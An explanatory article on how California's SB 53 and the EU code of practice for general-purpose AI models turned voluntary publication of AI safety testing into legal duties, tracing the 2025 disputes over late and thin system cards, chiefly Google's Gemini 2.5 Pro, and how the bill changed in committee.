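# How California's SB 53 and the EU code of practice made disclosure of AI safety testing mandatory

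## System cards and the two sets of rules

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the document an AI developer publishes with a new model to describe it and report the safety tests the developer ran. For years no law required one, so developers chose whether to publish a card, when to publish it and how much to include. Two sets of rules from 2025 changed that. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, commonly known by its bill number, SB 53. The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, with a chapter on safety and security.

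Lawmakers can fairly easily set a deadline for a document, but it is harder to ensure that the document describes the model people actually use, or that an outsider can check its claims about danger. How far the rules ensure either depends a good deal on how they define their terms and whom they bind.

### Cards, frameworks and thresholds

The AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its system card, a document about that particular release, described the tests Anthropic had run on the model, including tests of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic assessed the model under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks, and it applies to one model after another.

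A framework depends on its danger thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which stronger safeguards are due. A developer's statement that a model has or has not reached a threshold is a threshold claim, but the developer may be unable to tell. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic announced that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached this threshold, and it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

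METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has written a sample framework for an imaginary developer. As is usual, its summary covers the known unacceptable risks and how the company will detect and mitigate them. Both sets of rules build on this kind of document. SB 53 calls it a "frontier AI framework" and defines it as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The company must describe its approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds, its use of outside assessors, the security of its unreleased models and the risks of using its models internally.

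The EU version, the Safety and Security Framework, is more demanding on thresholds. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a company to justify its "systemic risk tiers", the code's name for danger thresholds, and to outline the safeguards each tier would need. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far, a forecast that SB 53 does not require.

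Under both sets of rules, the company sets its own risk thresholds. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that providers under the EU code decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. They must decide in advance, so that they cannot loosen the standard when a release is near. A claim about whether a model crosses a threshold therefore compares the model with the developer's own standard, which limits what anyone can learn from the claim even when it is true.

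### The promises before the laws

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to publish a report on each significant new model, describing the company's safety evaluations and the model's main limitations. This commitment applied only to models more powerful than the best then available and set no deadline for the report. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on the same matters came into force.

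That autumn, the UK government encouraged leading developers, in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), to publish their safety policies before the summit it was hosting on 1 and 2 November. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each pledged to publish a safety framework before the summit in France in February 2025. The frameworks would set out the thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

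On paper, that last promise was stricter than anything in SB 53, but nobody could enforce it. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a system card, its critics could cite only the companies' own promises.

In the findings that open SB 53, the California Legislature credited the major developers with making voluntary safety frameworks an industry practice. It also found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient", and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory and standardised. The bill's full text is available as *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws.

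### Whom the rules cover

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs in training. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

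The revenue line matters more than it may seem to. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, but the basic version of that report contains no safety tests. It gives such things as the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Only a large frontier developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, and only a large one must have a safety framework. A start-up with little revenue could train a model at the very front of the field and owe the public almost nothing about its dangers under this part of the law. (It would still have to report critical safety incidents to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, OES.)

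Article 51 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act creates a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure, belongs to it. When the code came out in July 2025, CSET counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above this threshold. The classification doesn't depend on the developer's revenue, although the code allows smaller companies to comply in simpler ways.

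The EU figure is also less rigid than California's. The European Commission can place a model in the class without relying on the figure, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. A provider can also contest the presumption by showing that its model presents no systemic risk despite the computing power used to train it, as Technology's Legal Edge explained in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

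Both thresholds can be changed, since a fixed number of operations soon becomes outdated. The Commission can amend its threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but the Legislature decides whether to adopt them.

### Which dangers count

SB 53 is about "catastrophic risk", and its definition has two parts that must both be present. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. And the incident must involve the model doing one of the following:

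- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an explainer on the law, lists the casualty and damage figures as a fourth alternative alongside these three. That reading makes the law seem much broader than it is. Under the statute, a model that escapes its user's control but does no great harm poses no catastrophic risk. The definition also excludes risks from information already publicly available in much the same form, lawful federal government activity, and harm caused by the model in combination with other software if the model did not contribute materially.

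The EU code does not set a minimum number of deaths for the risks it covers. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. They must then look for other systemic risks their model might pose, such as risks to public health, safety or fundamental rights. The AI Act defines systemic risk by how widely a model affects the EU market or society as a whole.

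Both SB 53 and the EU code list weapons and loss of control as risks, but only the code lists manipulation. Both also list hacking, but in different forms. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a comparison by two METR researchers (Kodama and Chen, 2026), describes the Californian risk as autonomous cyberattacks and the European one as cyber offence in general. The difference is large for a company writing a threshold claim about hacking, because a skilled criminal who directs a model throughout an attack seems to fall within the code's list but outside SB 53's wording on cyberattacks.

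### What "mandatory" means in California

SB 53 is an ordinary statute. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government, or where federal law preempts it.

SB 53's central requirement is that a large frontier developer "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. Kodama and Chen point out that the words "comply with" make a company's commitments in its framework legally binding. A company that ignored a threshold it had announced in response to the Seoul pledge risked bad press, but under SB 53 California's Attorney General can sue it for a civil penalty.

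SB 53 requires a company to describe how it sets thresholds, chooses tests and decides when to hold a model back, and then to follow what it has described. The law leaves those decisions to the company, so it is mainly about disclosure and keeping commitments. This also gives companies an incentive to write vague frameworks, which are easier to comply with than precise ones.

SB 53 lets a developer publish the information required in a transparency report as part of a larger document, such as a system card or model card. Developers can therefore comply by including it in their system cards, which were already customary before the law.

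### What "mandatory" means in the EU

The EU's AI Act is binding, and the code of practice is a way of complying with it. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. These duties go beyond disclosure, so a provider that published everything but did not mitigate the risks would still be in breach.

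Article 55 does not mention a Safety and Security Framework or a Model Report, in which a provider describes a particular model's risks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Both documents come from the code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the code as a voluntary tool, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Providers that sign the code have less paperwork and a known way to show that they comply.

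Adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, as the code's own objectives recognise. Some commentators have overstated its legal effect. CSET wrote in July 2025 that the code offered a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators would take adherence as proof of compliance. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) have since stated that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Under Article 55 of the AI Act, that presumption comes from following European harmonised standards, and providers may rely on the code only until such a standard is published.

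A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, remains under Article 55 and must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". In guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, the Commission says it expects such a company to explain how its measures meet the law, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the code. The code therefore remains the standard of comparison even for Meta. The Commission also warns that the company may face more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will understand less of what it is doing.

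Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, just before the rules took effect. The European Commission's current list is shorter, with 21 signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The AI company xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and must prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. The safety chapter matters only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of its reach.

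### The European dates

The duties under Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year, the AI Office was to help providers comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among these powers. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

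A large package of amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the enforcement powers, but it did not push back these dates, though news of "delays to the AI Act" may have suggested otherwise. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the delays apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or border control, which now have until December 2027 or August 2028. The amended timetable in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps August 2025 for the chapter on general-purpose models. The only exception is Article 101, on fines for their providers, which applies from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026.

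The amendments slightly changed the code's standing. The Commission can no longer approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure that would have given it general validity across the EU. Instead, it publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate, and providers may rely on a code it finds adequate.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were at the centre of the arguments about voluntary reporting. Because both came out before August 2025, the European rules will not apply to them until 2027, which puts them among the last models to be covered.

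## The complaints about late, missing and thin system cards

Most of the argument over system cards in 2025 concerned Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model on 25 March, labelled it "experimental" and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". The company did not publish a system card, and the dispute that followed was still going in late August. OpenAI and xAI faced similar criticism over three other releases that year.

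### Three weeks without a card

Within days, Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI, reported that Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety" and argued that the missing card broke the company's promises to governments. It also objected that, without a card, nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had tested if Gemini 2.5 Pro could help people build biological weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to do so, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was supposedly better than theirs.

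Google gave its first explanation on 2 April, when a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that documents were "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no card because the release was experimental. She said Google wanted to collect feedback from a limited release and publish a card at the production launch. But TIME later pointed out that Google had already opened the model to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people, because it wanted to get it "into more people's hands asap".

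A week after the "forthcoming" statement, Google had still not published a card. In the Fortune article *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) compared the release with Google's voluntary commitments, including the White House and Seoul pledges and a G7 code of conduct from October 2023. They also asked Google whether the UK AI Security Institute or its American counterpart, both government bodies that test advanced models, had tested this one. The spokesperson did not answer, even though Google had given earlier Gemini models to the UK institute.

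### The card of 16 April

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model. It has seven numbered pages and a cover. Much of it describes the model and compares its benchmark scores with those of five rivals. The safety results are in one small table of five automated measures, each given as a change from the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. On text prompts, for instance, the new model broke Google's content policies 3.6 percentage points less often.

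These measures cover ordinary harmful content and the tone of the model's refusals. They don't show whether the model could help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network. Google promised to cover that in a separate report on dangerous capabilities, which it said was "coming soon". The card of 16 April lists evaluations under Google's Frontier Safety Framework among the tests Google ran, but gives no results from them. *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) reported a complaint that the card did not mention the framework. That is not quite right, and the missing results were the more important omission.

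A Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate", according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). The company said it would publish a fuller technical report when it made the final version of the model generally available.

Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, thought the late and incomplete card suggested that Google "hadn't finished its safety testing before releasing its most powerful model". He said Google might instead have finished the tests and now had a policy of withholding the results until a full release.

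Google's documents do not settle which it was. In its 2 April statement, Google mentioned development tests and "assurance evaluations", which are internal checks by staff outside the model's team, but it did not mention tests of dangerous capabilities. The April card lists the framework's evaluations among activities "held prior to release", and the version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) updated on 9 May omits "prior to release" from that passage. This may be only an edit. But Google also wrote there that its tests of the earlier Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a danger threshold. A company that reasoned this way could have released the new model first and finished testing it later, as Bankston suspected.

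### When the longer report came out

Accounts of the dispute disagree about when Google published its "longer report", partly because there were two. The first was a 17-page expanded model card, which TIME dates to 28 April, and the second was the full technical report. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) dates a longer report to late June, months after the release of the full version of the model.

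Google's documents give a different date. The technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June 2025 on its first page. On the same day Doshi (2025), in *We're expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models*, announced the general release of Gemini 2.5 Pro and referred readers to the report. Google had therefore kept its promise to publish the report with the final version, but the public had been using Gemini 2.5 Pro for twelve weeks by then. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*, also told developers that the final version had "no changes" from the preview of 5 June. The report was either on time or three months late, depending on what counts as the release, and Google and its critics never agreed on that.

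The longer documents contained what the first card had left out. In the May version, Google said the model had reached none of its danger thresholds, which it calls "critical capability levels", but had reached an "alert threshold" for helping people carry out major cyberattacks. Google sets alert thresholds well below the danger thresholds as an early warning. It thought revised models might reach the danger threshold within months, so it planned to test more often and speed up its safeguards. This information was useful to anyone responsible for defending a network, but the public did not have it for the first month after release.

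In June Google added several pages on testing by outside groups, which it paid but did not name. One group had experts in biology, chemistry and logistics play attackers planning a mission, and found the model's steps too general to be of real use. Another found the model capable at cybersecurity tasks and much better at them than Gemini 1.5 Pro. The groups wrote their reports independently. Google's own experts then rated how severe the findings were and noted whether any crossed a danger threshold.

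### The letter from UK lawmakers

The dispute resumed on 29 August, when the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. TIME and Fortune reported 60 signatories. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, including members of both houses at Westminster and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. One of them is Des Browne, a former Defence Secretary.

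The signatories accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" and made three demands. The first, a response to Doshi's explanation in April, was that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it. The signatories argued that a model anyone on the internet can use is "deployed in every meaningful sense", whatever the company calls it. They also wanted Google to publish a timeline for the safety reports on all its future models and, for each release, to name the government agencies and other outsiders that tested the model and state exactly when they did so.

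Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. A spokesperson said the company's models went through "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute. The company also named three other outside testers for the first time: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

But Google told TIME that it had given the UK institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model on 25 March. The institute's findings therefore could not have influenced the decision to release it.

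How far this broke the Seoul pledges is less clear than either side suggested. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the campaign group PauseAI, alleged two violations, including one of the "spirit" of the pledge to assess risks before deployment. But that pledge asked companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", which gives Google a defence. The pledge also set no date for publishing a report, so a card that came three weeks late did not clearly break it.

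The other allegation, about the pledge to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks, is stronger. Reporters asked Google about this in April and got no answer. The June technical report mentions that Google engages outside groups, "including domain experts and a government body", for models that improve significantly, but does not name the body. Google confirmed the UK institute's role to TIME five months after the release.

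PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that other companies' apparent violations also concerned him, and that the group had picked Google because it was nearby. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

### GPT-4.1, Deep Research and Grok 4

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card on 14 April 2025, two days before Google published its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get its own card because it was "not a frontier model" (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). OpenAI argued that its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

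The argument that GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's strongest model has some merit. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini that same week with a safety report, and a weaker model from the same company will often be less dangerous. But OpenAI was also promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an earlier model whose safety tests had shown some risks below the company's thresholds. Kahn and Nolan concluded that whether GPT-4.1 exceeded those thresholds was "unknown". A model can be third in a company's range and still cross a threshold that its predecessor did not.

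CyberScoop reported a more practical objection from Jurinčić, a security tester at SplxAI who, with colleagues, had taken four to five hours to write security instructions that GPT-4.1 would follow reliably. Jurinčić expected many businesses to upgrade from GPT-4o because OpenAI kept comparing the two models in its marketing. Those with less expertise would probably keep their old instructions and be exposed to any new weaknesses, whether or not OpenAI classed the model as frontier.

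OpenAI kept its position when it later brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. However, it opened a "Safety Evaluations Hub" and promised to publish its internal safety results more often, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*.

OpenAI's handling of Deep Research, a research tool released in February 2025, looks more like Google's. TIME reported that OpenAI published the safety report 22 days after the release, the same delay as for Google's first card. OpenAI replied that it had done "rigorous safety testing" before the release. It had also given Transformer some information about that testing, but only on request.

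xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. At the end of August, according to TIME, it had not yet released any safety report for the model. TIME's article contains no reply from xAI, so there is no defence to set beside the charge.

### Four complaints

Critics made four complaints, often several in the same sentence: a report was late or missing, it was too thin, it did not make clear which version of the model the company had tested, and nobody could check its threshold claim. These need separating because a rule that deals with one may do nothing about the others.

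Lateness drew by far the most attention. It made the headlines in Fortune and TechCrunch, and it was the main charge in the lawmakers' letter. Bankston complained that companies' safety reporting was failing to "keep pace with their actual model releases". AIChief's *Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro AI report lacks key safety insights* reported that Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, also criticised Google over timeliness. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Fortune that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and "look into the safety aspects later". Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and a signatory of the letter, also used the example of a car. The complaint probably spread because people could make it without technical knowledge, by comparing a model's release date with the date of its safety report.

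The second complaint was that the cards were too thin. Bankston called the April card "meager documentation", and Gülen reported that Woodside and Peter Wildeford, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, were disappointed by how sparse it was. Meta's card for Llama 4, which was of similar length, drew the same criticism. The complaint against Google became much weaker once the 17-page card appeared, but the August letter repeated it, objecting to a "minimal 'model card'" without "any substantive detail about external evaluations". The signatories did not mention that Google's June report had several pages on external evaluations.

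Hardly anyone complained about which versions of a model had been tested. Bankston came closest. Google had said that it would publish a full report "once per model family", and he worried that versions fine-tuned for purposes such as coding or cybersecurity would get no results of their own, although they can behave very differently from the original model. The signatories of the letter asked for the "exact timelines" of outside testing, which would let readers work out which version the testers had used. The problem arose with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released three dated versions between March and June, and repeated only some of its tests on the May version.

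The complaint about threshold claims was partly about trust. In AIChief's paraphrase, Wildeford considered it "impossible to assess" whether Google's safety measures met its public promises. Baroness Kidron, another signatory, wanted to know who had tested the model and to "have faith in the process". In mid-April there was no claim to check, because the first card gave no threshold results.

The later documents did contain such claims, but an outsider could do little with them. One of Google's thresholds concerns the ability to automate AI research, which it tested with a set of research tasks called RE-Bench. In the summary table of the May card, Google gives the model an average score of 0.73, where 1 is a good human solution. A few pages later, it gives the average as roughly 10 to 30% of human expert performance. Google noted that it had recalculated the figure in the table using METR's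 method, and it seems to have left the old text in place.

Either way, Google concluded that the model was below its alert threshold for this ability. In June it described that threshold as an average score "set higher than the human performance", but did not give the number.

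## How far the complaints shaped the two sets of rules

The complaints came too late to start either set of rules. A California senator had already proposed opening companies' safety records in 2024, and the European drafters had finished three versions of their code before 25 March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report. Six months after that release, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires a company to publish a report when it releases a model. The complaints could still have influenced particular clauses, and there is some evidence that they did in California.

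### The bill Newsom vetoed

SB 53 is the successor to SB 1047, a 2024 bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener of San Francisco. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, compares the two bills. SB 1047 would have placed much heavier demands on developers. It would have required them to write safety protocols before training a model, be able to shut it down completely, and assess it before release. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have overseen these rules with the help of outside auditors. A developer whose model caused harm could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

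SB 1047 would also have required developers to publish redacted versions of the records they had to keep, and would have let the Attorney General request the full versions. California legislators were therefore considering mandatory disclosure well before anyone complained about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He accepted that "safety protocols must be adopted", but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller ones. He also wanted any law to rest on an empirical analysis of where the technology was going, and he asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to produce one. They led what became the Joint California Policy Working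 Group on AI Frontier Models.

### What the working group knew and used

The group circulated a draft on 18 March 2025, a week before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The draft already had a section on transparency, so the group had taken up the subject before the dispute. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out on 17 June, the same day Google published its full technical report on the model. In between, the group received more than 60 comments, which the final version took into account, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). The group therefore had three months in which it could have added Google's conduct as an example.

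*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* mentions no late or missing system cards in its chapter on transparency or its survey of what had changed since the veto. To show that developers were secretive, the report relied on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they disclosed. The average was 47% for information about risks, 31% for safeguards and 15% for the effects of models once in use. These scores predate the disputes of 2025 and measure how much companies disclosed, not whether they did so on time.

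The report does cite Gemini 2.5 Pro, but as evidence of danger. Bommasani and colleagues quoted Google's finding that the model had passed its alert threshold for cyberattacks, alongside similar warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic, to show that the evidence of severe risk had grown since March. Google had published this finding only in its longer card. One of the OpenAI passages they quoted refers to the system card for Deep Research, which came out about three weeks after the product. The report doesn't mention that both cards were late.

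The only testing controversy the report names concerns OpenAI's o3, which the research organisation Epoch assessed before release on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Bommasani and colleagues cited this as a recent incident that showed the need for firmer norms on outside testing. They wanted the public to know how long and how deeply outsiders could examine a model, whether the developer paid them, and whether it restricted what they could disclose. The UK lawmakers asked for much the same in their August letter to Google, after the Californian recommendation.

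The group's case for mandatory disclosure relied mostly on history. Tobacco companies had confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful while paying for public statements that cast doubt on it. Oil companies had forecast global warming accurately and then called such forecasts speculative. The group concluded that governments should "trust but verify" by requiring companies to disclose what they know and having independent parties check it. Some commenters on the draft thought the comparison unfair because AI companies were already publishing safety reports and system cards voluntarily. The group could have answered this objection by pointing to the spring's events, but it did not. It acknowledged that AI companies' motives might differ from tobacco companies' and kept the comparison.

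### The expansion of SB 53 in July

Until the summer, SB 53 would have protected whistleblowers at AI companies and created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and start-ups, but it had no reporting duty of this kind. Wiener announced a much larger version of the bill on 9 July in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. It would require large developers to publish their safety protocols, issue a transparency report "before or concurrently with" the deployment of each new model, and report serious incidents to the state.

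Wiener credited the working group for the new provisions. He also pointed to the US Senate's 99 to 1 vote a few weeks earlier to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, which removed the most obvious reason for a state not to pass one. He named Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that had promised to test their models and adopt safety protocols, and said the bill would write those promises into law so that all developers would compete on equal terms. He praised several Californian developers for "industry-leading safety practices" and did not mention the missing Gemini model card. He had reason to be tactful if he wanted the industry's cooperation, so the omission proves little about his motives.

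Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's three sponsors, was among those who publicly criticised Google in April over the timing and thinness of its model card. This is the closest personal link between the dispute and the law. Yet in the letter of support that the committee printed in July, the Secure AI Project and its allies traced the transparency report to the working group's passage on testing before deployment. They also argued that the bill required little of large companies "compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Advocates of a mandatory report had a tactical reason to present it as normal practice, because that made it seem less burdensome.

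### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic published its own plan, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, on 7 July, two days before Wiener's announcement. It proposed that the largest developers publish a safety framework, which it called a secure development framework, and a system card for each model when they deployed it. Smaller companies would be exempt, and Anthropic suggested annual revenue of about $100 million as one possible cut-off.

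The plan closely resembles SB 53, but Wiener's amendments are dated 8 July, so it is very unlikely to have been their source. It did influence the bill a week later, when the committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million and cited Anthropic's figure to explain the choice. There is also another possible explanation for the deadline in SB 53 in Anthropic's proposal. Anthropic already published its cards on release day, so it would naturally propose that everyone else do the same, and it would gain from a rule that constrained its rivals but required no change from it.

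When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September, it listed Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with approaches similar to its own. But it warned that, without a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety work and publish less about it as their models grew stronger. This is close to the critics' complaint, though Anthropic described it as a future danger.

### The committee and the Gemini card

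The Assembly committee, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, tightened the bill on 16 July, and the Gemini card had a traceable effect on the changes. The committee took the alert-threshold passage from the working group's report and noted that Google and OpenAI had both used thresholds to describe the danger of their models. The bill already covered testing procedures and safeguards but not thresholds, and Wiener agreed to add them. Developers would have to publish their thresholds, state in each transparency report whether the model had reached one, and explain why their evidence supported that conclusion. They would also have to notify the Attorney General the first time a model reached a threshold.

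The Gemini card helped shape SB 53 as a good example, because the committee wanted other companies to disclose what Google had eventually disclosed. The committee also expected that outside experts could verify developers' reports by testing models against the published thresholds. That was optimistic, given that Google had published its alert threshold for automating AI research without the number an outsider would need.

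The committee observed that system cards "vary widely in detail and depth", which could make some models seem safer than others only because their developers had written different kinds of card. This is a milder version of the critics' complaint about thin cards, and the committee did not name any company in making it.

The bill's light penalties for lateness are harder to reconcile with the idea that Google's delay inspired the law. The July amendments sorted violations into tiers, and the committee gave publishing a report late as its example of the mildest tier. A developer that broke the rules unknowingly and endangered nobody would have owed at most $10,000. For a first such violation, it would have had 30 days after a warning to fix the problem, which it could do by publishing the report. A company that knowingly published late could have owed up to $100,000. Google chose to wait, so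 it might have faced the higher fine, but $100,000 would hardly have mattered to it.

### Who opposed the bill

Trade associations led the opposition to SB 53, and no frontier developer registered against the bill under its own name. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that a detailed report issued when a model is released would expose the model's weaknesses to attackers and help competitors. It also objected to a $100 million threshold for computing costs, which was in SB 1047 but not in the bill before the committee.

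The California Chamber of Commerce, writing with other trade groups, opposed the bill unless the Legislature amended it. Its main objection was that the bill singled out large developers, although a small company could also build a dangerous model. It cited the Chinese firm DeepSeek, as the working group had when making the same point. The Chamber also compared publishing detailed security practices to a bank putting the locations of its cameras online. Three months after the argument over Google's first model card, it wanted the new transparency report removed from the bill. It proposed that developers rely instead on the model cards they already published, with only "a high-level summary of evaluations" and of any outside testing.

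### What the Legislature cut

The bill had shrunk by early September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis titled *SB 53* (2025), for a hearing on 11 September, lists more than a dozen changes and gives one reason for all of them: "to address opposition concerns". It does not match each change to the group that asked for it, but some can be matched by comparing the September text with the trade groups' July letter.

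| Subject | After the July amendments | In September | What the trade groups had asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Describes tests and safeguards "in specific detail" | Describes the company's approach | More general descriptions |
| Transparency report | Results, the reasoning behind them, and outside testers' access and independence | Summaries, and the extent of outside testers' involvement | A high-level summary in existing model cards |
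| False statements about risk | Prohibited | Prohibited, unless made reasonably and in good faith | A requirement of intent |
| Changes to who is covered | The Attorney General may make them by regulation | The Department of Technology advises the Legislature | No unchecked power for the Attorney General |

The change in the second row had the largest effect on what a reader of a system card can learn. The July text would have required a developer to state how much access outsiders had before deployment, when they had it, and what the developer forbade them to reveal. Those details would have helped show which version of a model an outsider had tested. The September text requires a developer to state only the extent of outsiders' involvement. It also dropped the separate duties to state whether a model had reached a threshold, to tell the Attorney General when one did so for the first time,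 and to describe how far outsiders could reproduce the company's assessments.

The independent audit was also removed from the bill. The committee had added it in July, following the working group and a similar clause in New York's RAISE Act, on the grounds that nobody would let students "grade their own exams". From 2030 an outside auditor would have checked each year whether a large developer had kept to its safety framework. The auditor would also have identified any passage too unclear to check, which would have discouraged vague frameworks. The committee chose 2030 because there were still few qualified auditors, a problem that several people had raised with the working group. The trade groups' July letter does not discuss the audit, which was not yet in the bill they were answering. The groups may well have pressed for its removal afterwards, but the committee records only "opposition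 concerns". In September it noted, with what reads like regret, that the clause had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation.

The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, but the higher figure had applied only to a developer that knowingly created a serious danger more than once. The limit for a first such offence was already $1 million. The September text replaced the tiers with a single range, with the fine depending on severity, and dropped the 30-day grace period. A late report that would have brought a fine of at most $10,000 under the July text could now, in principle, bring a much larger one. The trade groups, which had asked for 60 days to correct mistakes, protested that the bill threatened a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error".

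The third large cut concerned models that a company uses internally, whether or not it later releases them. The July text would have required developers to publish their assessments of the catastrophic risks of such use. The committee had supported this because the most serious risks might appear well before a model reached the public. The September text instead required large developers to send summaries of the assessments to OES, which must keep them confidential. This change is consistent with the trade groups' general argument about security, but they still thought quarterly summaries were unnecessary and doubted that OES could protect them from hackers.

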